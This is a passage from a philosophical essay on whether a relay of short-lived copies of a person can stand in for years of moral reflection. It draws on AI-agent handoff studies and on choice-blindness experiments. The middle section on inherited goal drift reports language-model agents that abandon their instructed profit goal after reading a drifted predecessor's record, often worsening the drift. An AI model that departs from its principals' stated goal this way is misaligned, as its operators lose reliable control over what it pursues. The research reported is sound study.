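A new agent did as well as the old one if it could read the full record. Cutting the record to 300 characters hurt performance somewhat, but most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. Liu attributes this to rules that become visible only over several lives. An agent that sees a lamp blink once and doesn't know it matters leaves the blink out of its note, so the next agent can't connect it with its own observations.

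The first of these findings is less encouraging for the woman than it looks. A language model's memory of its earlier runs is already text, so a new agent that receives it gets nearly everything. But a copy of a person can't acquire ten years of memories and changes of feeling by reading about them.

When a note by one of the two strongest models stated a rule correctly, the next note did too almost nine times out of ten, but false statements were corrected in the next note only 16 to 20 percent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes did not improve when Liu asked for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Longer notes did help, probably because they had room for observations not yet explained. With notes of 1,500 characters, the relay's score on the ten games rose from 1.65 to 3.83.

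The relay lost almost nothing on games that the single agent solved within two lives, but it lost about one mark on games that the agent solved after the fourth life or didn't solve at all. Stronger models still lost marks, but on harder games. By analogy, a relay should do well on questions that one copy can settle in a day, but the woman wants the ten years for questions that take longer.

People may lose less in handoffs. Liu modelled the design on an experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which people played unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each player had two lives and then wrote a message for the next. These chains did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. However, those players could pass on a route through the game, which was useless in Liu's games because the layouts changed, and many of Liu's rules take more than one life to discover. Liu could also count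 exactly what a note left out because every game has a known set of rules, whereas there is no such set to check a note about the moral standing of pigs against.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied a single handoff in more realistic work. They interrupted an AI agent while it was fixing a fault in a real program and had a second agent take over. In one version, the second agent got only the half-changed files. In others, it also got a full log of the first agent's work, or notes about it. They did this at 181 points in 75 tasks, with three different models taking over.

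Files without a history show little of the first agent's reasoning. When the successor was the same model as the first agent, it typically needed 99 steps with the files alone, 53 to 55 with notes and 41 with the full log. It solved 46 percent of the tasks with the files alone, 51 percent with notes and 52 percent with the log, though the gain from notes could have been due to chance. The history helped most when the first agent had already seen a test fail, since the files don't show that a change was a response to a failure. Notes with fixed headings did about as well as free-form ones.

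The study had no uninterrupted agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how much is lost in a handoff overall. Successors in the study often reached the same result by doing more work. That extra work would matter more in a relay, where each copy has only one day and may spend all of it rediscovering why her predecessor rejected an argument.

### Inherited goals

A relay's main protection against value drift is that every copy starts with the original's values. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using AI agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The agents had instructions to maximise profit, but received messages during the simulation pressing them to favour environmentally friendly companies. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gradually gave in. The newer models kept to their goal for all thirty rounds, apart from minor fluctuations.

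Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The newer models had the original instructions and could see everything GPT-4o-mini had done. Two models that had resisted the pressure when working alone, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, now continued the drift and usually made it worse. Others recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

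In a second test, the agents had to cut emissions first and later switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten rounds of the second before the newer models took over. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they left the old environmental investments in place. Copies might do the same. A copy who becomes convinced that only the intensity of pain matters could apply this to new work on insects but keep a figure for fish that earlier copies had based on another principle.

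So an agent that starts fresh with the right goal may still abandon it after reading a record of somebody else doing so. A person's values surely go deeper than a paragraph of instructions, and she can ask herself whether she agrees with what she reads. The results also varied by model and setting, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. But these agents had a much easier task than the copies, because they were given the goal in plain words. A copy who reads that the woman should care more about insects has no such text to compare it with, and can't easily tell whether her predecessors have drifted or learned something.

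### What a copy has time to read

Liu's best remedy was to let whoever writes a note read the complete record first. A human copy could do this only in the early days of a relay, while the record is still short. At 250 words a minute, she can read 150,000 words, or about 0.9 megabytes, in ten hours. At ten hours a day, she would need about three years to read a one-gigabyte record.

Even if each copy wrote only 2,000 words instead of filling the file, ten years of notes would come to 7.3 million words, or 49 days of reading. A copy also needs time to think. If she reads for two hours, she gets through 30,000 words, which is everything the first fifteen copies wrote, or about eight words from each of the 3,650.

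Many copies could share the reading, since a copy may ask for parallel sequences. Forty-nine copies could read the 7.3 million words in a day and report what they found. But Liu's hidden rules became apparent only when somebody combined separate observations, and if two observations fell in different readers' portions, no copy would see both. To make sure that some copy sees each pair of passages, the designer could cut the record into 98 parts, each half a day's reading, and give a copy to each pair of parts. That would take 4,753 copies, more than the relay itself, and none would have time left to write.

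In practice, someone or something has to select what each copy sees, and a simple rule can produce a bad selection. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a language model that kept a running summary over many sessions, including a note of a favourite skincare brand. As the summary grew from 340 words to 1,255, the line about the brand moved from 40 percent of the way through to 93 percent. Later versions went over the word limit and lost text from the end, including the brand. By session 50, the only line left about skincare concerned a niece who drank 2,825 millilitres a day for her skin.

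A copy would choose more sensibly than that, but she would choose based on what the original cares about now. The woman feels nothing for insects this morning, and neither does any copy when she wakes up. If copy 300 writes a powerful case for taking insects seriously, copy 301 may read it and decide that it doesn't belong in the 30,000 words that everyone should see. Any later copy could still look it up, but she would first have to think that insects were worth an hour of the one day she has.

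## How to check a relay's conclusion before treating it as the person's

If a relay can lose the case for insects because one copy left it off a reading list, the last copy's acceptance of the record is weak evidence that the relay worked. A designer who gets "a fifth" back can still test that conclusion, and can use fresh copies to run some tests that nobody could run on an ordinary person. The order of the tests matters, because a copy who has seen the conclusion can't judge the arguments as though she hadn't.

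### Choosing the standard before the result

The designer should first write down whether the relay has to reach a certain end state, follow a certain process or win the original person's approval, because the same evidence counts differently under each requirement. For example, a relay that reaches a different conclusion from continuous reflection has failed if the definition requires ten years of continuous growth, but not if the definition makes the relay itself the standard, as QACI does.

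The designer has to choose the definition before running the relay. Almost any figure will satisfy some definition, so someone who wants to accept a fifth could otherwise pick a definition afterwards that allows it. Writing down which decision depends on the figure also helps, since a check that is good enough for a farming reform that needs a twentieth may be too coarse for one that needs a quarter.

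A written standard can still be the wrong one. Yudkowsky wanted to use an initial definition of volition to choose its replacement, and he allowed that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each self-consistent. The best a designer can do at this stage is ask the original person which standard she wants and keep her answer.

### Rebuilding the case with the verdict hidden

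Next, the designer takes the arguments and evidence for the verdict, removes the figure and anything that reveals it, such as a farming policy calculated from it, and gives the rest to twenty fresh copies. Each works for a day and writes down her own figure. If most of their figures are near a fifth, the original figure follows from the record by the woman's own standards and is unlikely to be a writing mistake or a line that later copies merely repeated.

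However, these twenty copies will have read a case put together by copies who believed the verdict. To allow for that, the designer can give twenty more copies an equally long and polished case for a half, drawn from the same library. If the first group arrives at a fifth and the second at a half, the test has mostly shown that a day's reading can persuade this woman of either figure. If both groups end up near a fifth, the result is much more impressive, because the second group got there after reading a case for a different figure.

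A failure is harder to interpret, because twenty copies could all reject a conclusion that the ten-year thinker would accept. In the earlier example about fish, the conclusion depended on two premises that the original doubts, and a copy has time to overcome only one of those doubts in a day. The designer can test the premises separately by having one group read only the biology and another only the ethics. If each group accepts its premise, the copies probably rejected the conclusion because a day was too short. If nobody in one group accepts its premise, the designer knows which episodes to look at. And if a copy was moved by something she couldn't put into writing, such as an afternoon with a sow, the blind copies need to have that experience too.

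Even a perfect reconstruction covers only what the designer gave the copies to read. None of the twenty copies would notice that the case for insects was missing. They also share the woman's blind spots, so acceptance of an argument by all twenty is little more evidence that it is sound than acceptance by one.

### Asking someone to ratify it

Even after the reconstruction, nobody has considered the whole case and accepted the conclusion. The designer could give the original a day to review the verdict and its history, but the original would be in much the same position as the last copy, with too much to read and two doubts to overcome in that time.

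One longer-lived copy would be a better judge. At 2,000 words per copy, the whole record takes 49 days to read, so a copy who lives for ninety days would have about six weeks left to think after reading it. She could be persuaded about fish in the first month and about intensity in the second, and hold both opinions at once. If she kept 99.9 percent of her direct links to the original each day, the rate assumed earlier, she would still have 91 percent of them after ninety days.

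If this copy approves, then a single person close to the original knows the reasons for the conclusion and endorses it because of them, which none of the other checks can provide. Under a definition that requires approval, the remaining question would be whether the original accepts this copy as her proxy. Under the other definitions, the copy's approval is only evidence. She didn't reach the conclusion herself, and spending ninety days reading one record might persuade almost anybody. The copy should at least see the relay's history as well as the finished case, including the arguments copies discarded, the points where the relay reversed itself, and the premises somebody took on trust.

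### Why a signature is weak evidence

People sometimes defend a moral opinion they rejected a few minutes earlier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

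The experimenters used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of the participants' answers. The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant folded the page over. Underneath were the same statements, some of them reversed. The ratings didn't change, so a person who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

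Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Participants caught 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed issues, counting people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the explanations. Based on their ratings, 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally against their own stated view at least once. Participants missed 31 percent of the reversals even when they had originally chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions did no better than the others.

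Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, studied whether the effect of the false answers lasts. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people rated political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, and others also had to give reasons. Participants accepted about half of the false answers.

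A few minutes later they rated the same statements on paper. Where they had accepted a false answer, 73 percent of the new ratings in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second were on the opposite side from the original ones. A week later the figures were 41 and 47 percent, compared with 12 and 17 percent for statements whose answers the tablet had not changed.

Giving reasons made the effect larger. In the first few minutes, people who accepted a false answer and only confirmed it shifted by about 17 points, while those who explained it shifted by roughly ten points more. This matters for ratification because a careful designer might well ask the ninety-day copy to write an essay supporting the verdict before she signs, and writing it could persuade her to accept the verdict.

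*Depolarizing American voters*, which used similar methods in the United States, suggests that people infer their opinions from what they appear to have written. They presumably reason that either these are their real views or they made several large mistakes on a simple form. Participants corrected only 12 percent of the false answers in an experiment with a paper trick, and 41 percent in an experiment with a different design and a less convincing trick. Someone reading a relay's record will be very tempted to make the same inference, because people with the reader's own mind and prose style really did write it.

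*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that, before an election, Swedish voters detected no more than 22 percent of the alterations made to their own answers, and that the procedure could shift how they meant to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Participants in that study were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

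Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) go further in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, the newest challenge. They had 64 people choose between pairs of pictures and sometimes showed them the rejected picture as their choice. Judging by what participants could identify afterwards, they had noticed 65.5 percent of the switches they let pass without comment. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the switches were part of the experiment. Nobody has shown that this holds for moral opinions, and reluctance to complain doesn't easily explain why people gave different answers on paper a week later. Even if it did hold, it wouldn't reassure the designer much, because someone who notices a wrong answer and says nothing may also sign it.

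The ninety-day copy is better placed than a stranger in a park. She has months instead of minutes, she sees the full argument, and nobody has to lie to her about where it came from. The designer can measure how much better placed she is by giving other ninety-day copies false verdicts with equally respectable histories. Suppose the designer gives the relay's verdict an even chance of being sound. If such copies sign 90 percent of sound verdicts and 60 percent of unsound ones, a signature raises that chance only to 60 percent. If they sign just 10 percent of the unsound ones, it raises the chance to 90 percent.

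The original should agree to this test before anyone saves her state. Every copy then wakes up knowing that some verdicts are false and that the designer wants objections, which should remove most of the reluctance that Grassi and colleagues found. Each copy should also write down her own figure before she sees the relay's, and say how confident she is in each.

### Ten relays and ten continuous runs

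None of this shows whether long reflection would have produced the same figure. To test that, the designer can run both the relay and continuous reflection for as long as a person can safely endure, perhaps a month with good company. Each method needs more than one run, because even two continuous runs may differ. The designer also has to change something small between runs, such as the first book on the desk, because a simulation with no randomness would otherwise repeat itself.

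Suppose all ten relays end near a tenth, while two of ten continuous runs end near a tenth and the other eight near a half. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the method made no difference. Twelve of the twenty runs ended near a tenth, and if the method made no difference, these were equally likely to be any twelve. There are 125,970 ways to pick twelve runs from twenty. Only 45 of them include all ten relays, and another 45 include all ten continuous runs, which would be equally lopsided the other way. The probability is therefore 90 in 125,970, or about 0.0007, so relaying very probably changed the outcome, though the test doesn't show which outcome is better.

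Now suppose six of ten relays and five of ten continuous runs end at a tenth. This result is no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't rule one out. With so few runs, it is compatible with relays reaching a tenth anywhere from about 30 percentage points less often than continuous runs to about 45 points more often. Even if relays ended at a tenth 80 percent of the time and continuous runs 40 percent, ten runs of each would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level only about one time in four. The designer would need close to thirty of each to have a good chance of detecting it.

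A month-long test can miss slow changes, however many times it is run. A month is enough to expose a handoff that loses a tenth of the view each time, because in the earlier model such a relay falls behind within weeks. But suppose that living with a question gradually alters the woman's sympathies, closing 0.1 percent of the remaining distance each day, and that none of this change gets through a handoff. After a month the continuous thinker has gone 3 percent of the way and the last copy 0.1 percent, and no practical number of runs would separate them. After ten years the thinker has gone 97 percent of the way, and after a century essentially all of it, while the last copy has still gone only 0.1 percent.

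Varying the length of the episodes within the month would help, with some relays using one-day episodes, some three-day and some ten-day. If the conclusions shift steadily as episodes get longer, handoffs are probably affecting the result, and a longer relay will probably be further off. The woman herself could also spend a month on the question, which would be only one run but a useful check on the simulation.

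### When each answer approves of itself

Suppose the relays do end at a tenth and the continuous runs mostly end at a half. The designer might ask the people at the end of each process which figure is right, but each will probably defend their own.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the same predicament in ordinary life. You can teach philosophy in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and you will come to prefer whichever life you choose. In his other example, a bachelor knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries, because he will adopt standards his marriage can't meet, and that he will prefer to be married if he stays single.

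An option is *ratifiable* if, once you have taken it, you will judge it at least as good as the alternatives. Both careers pass that test, so it can't help you choose between them. Neither of the bachelor's options passes, but he still has to choose one. The woman could be in the same position if the relay's last copy defers to someone with more experience, while the continuous thinker worries that she has drifted and would rather trust a fresh copy. That would be a case of what Yudkowsky called muddle.

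Telling the last copy and the continuous thinker about each other may not bring them any closer to agreement. Information can change some desires, and the bachelor may stop wanting to marry once he learns that he would regret it. But Bykvist points out that this works only if the person wants the desire satisfied on the condition that he still has it, and ideals usually don't carry that condition. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if by then he has stopped caring about honesty. Someone who cares about pigs presumably wants them spared even if she stops caring.

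Going by the person's actual preferences doesn't settle the matter either. If those are her preferences after the choice, then whichever career she takes is the better one, which doesn't help her decide. If they are her preferences now, the answer is stable but gives no weight to any later change in her.

Bykvist's own solution is to compare how strongly you would favour each life while living it. If you would love the fiddler's life more than the philosopher's, the fiddler's is better for you. This is a sensible way to compare two lives, although he concedes that it doesn't cover conflicts between what a person wants at different times. But it's a poor way to decide how much a pig's pain matters, because it would favour whichever process produced the more fervent believer, and a process that turned the woman into a fanatic would rank highly.

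### Acting on a disagreement

The cause of the difference between the relay and the continuous thinkers is a better guide than who approves of it. The designer can show the continuous thinkers' notes to fresh copies. If the copies move to a half, the relay's copies had probably missed an argument, and the designer can add it to the record and restart the relay. If they stay at a tenth, the designer should find out what changed the thinkers. Perhaps they stopped caring whether an animal was cute, or picked up the opinions of the people they had dinner with. The designer can describe the change to the original without saying which figure it favours, and ask whether she would count it as growth.

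If she says the change would be damage, there is a good case for preferring the relay, because its copies stayed close to her. If she says it is growth she has long hoped for, their closeness is a poor reason to hold her back, and the case for the continuous runs is stronger. She would then be trusting people she can't fully understand, based on evidence from a month.

Often she won't know. The designer could then act only where the two methods agree. Of the two farming reforms, the one that needs a twentieth would go ahead, and the one that needs more than a quarter would wait. But if a half is right, the designer's caution harms the pigs every day that the second reform waits.

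Agreement between the runs may also shrink as they get longer. A commenter on *CEV* argued that the further people's wishes are extrapolated, the harder it is to make them cohere, and preferred to find the common ground first and extrapolate from there. The comment was about different people, but two ways of extending one woman's thinking could diverge in the same way.

The last option is to leave the question open, as Yudkowsky proposed for extrapolations that are too unpredictable. This works when the decision can wait or when a trial is possible, such as running the second reform in one district for two years. If nobody can trace the disagreement to a mistake, or to a change the woman has already judged, the designer should do what both methods support, prefer steps that are easy to undo, and leave the rest open.

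The table gives a verdict on the relay's figure for each kind of definition. "Passes" means that blind copies rebuild the case, the ninety-day copy signs it while her counterparts reject most false verdicts, and enough month-long runs show no sizeable difference.

| What the definition requires | The relay passes | Blind copies can't rebuild the case | Relays and continuous runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
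| An end state, such as having weighed all the arguments | A reasonable estimate, open to revision | Don't rely on it until a longer-lived copy has tried | Favour the method that weighed more of the arguments, if either did |
| Continuous growth over many years | A tentative estimate, weaker the longer the period | Weak evidence, since slow growth may be what the copies lack | Not her view; use the continuous runs or leave the question open |
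| The relay itself | Hers by definition | Still hers by definition, but a reason to doubt the definition | Still hers by definition, but a reason to doubt the definition |
| The original's approval | Hers, if she accepts it too | Hers only if she knowingly accepts it on trust | Hers only if she chooses it after seeing both answers |
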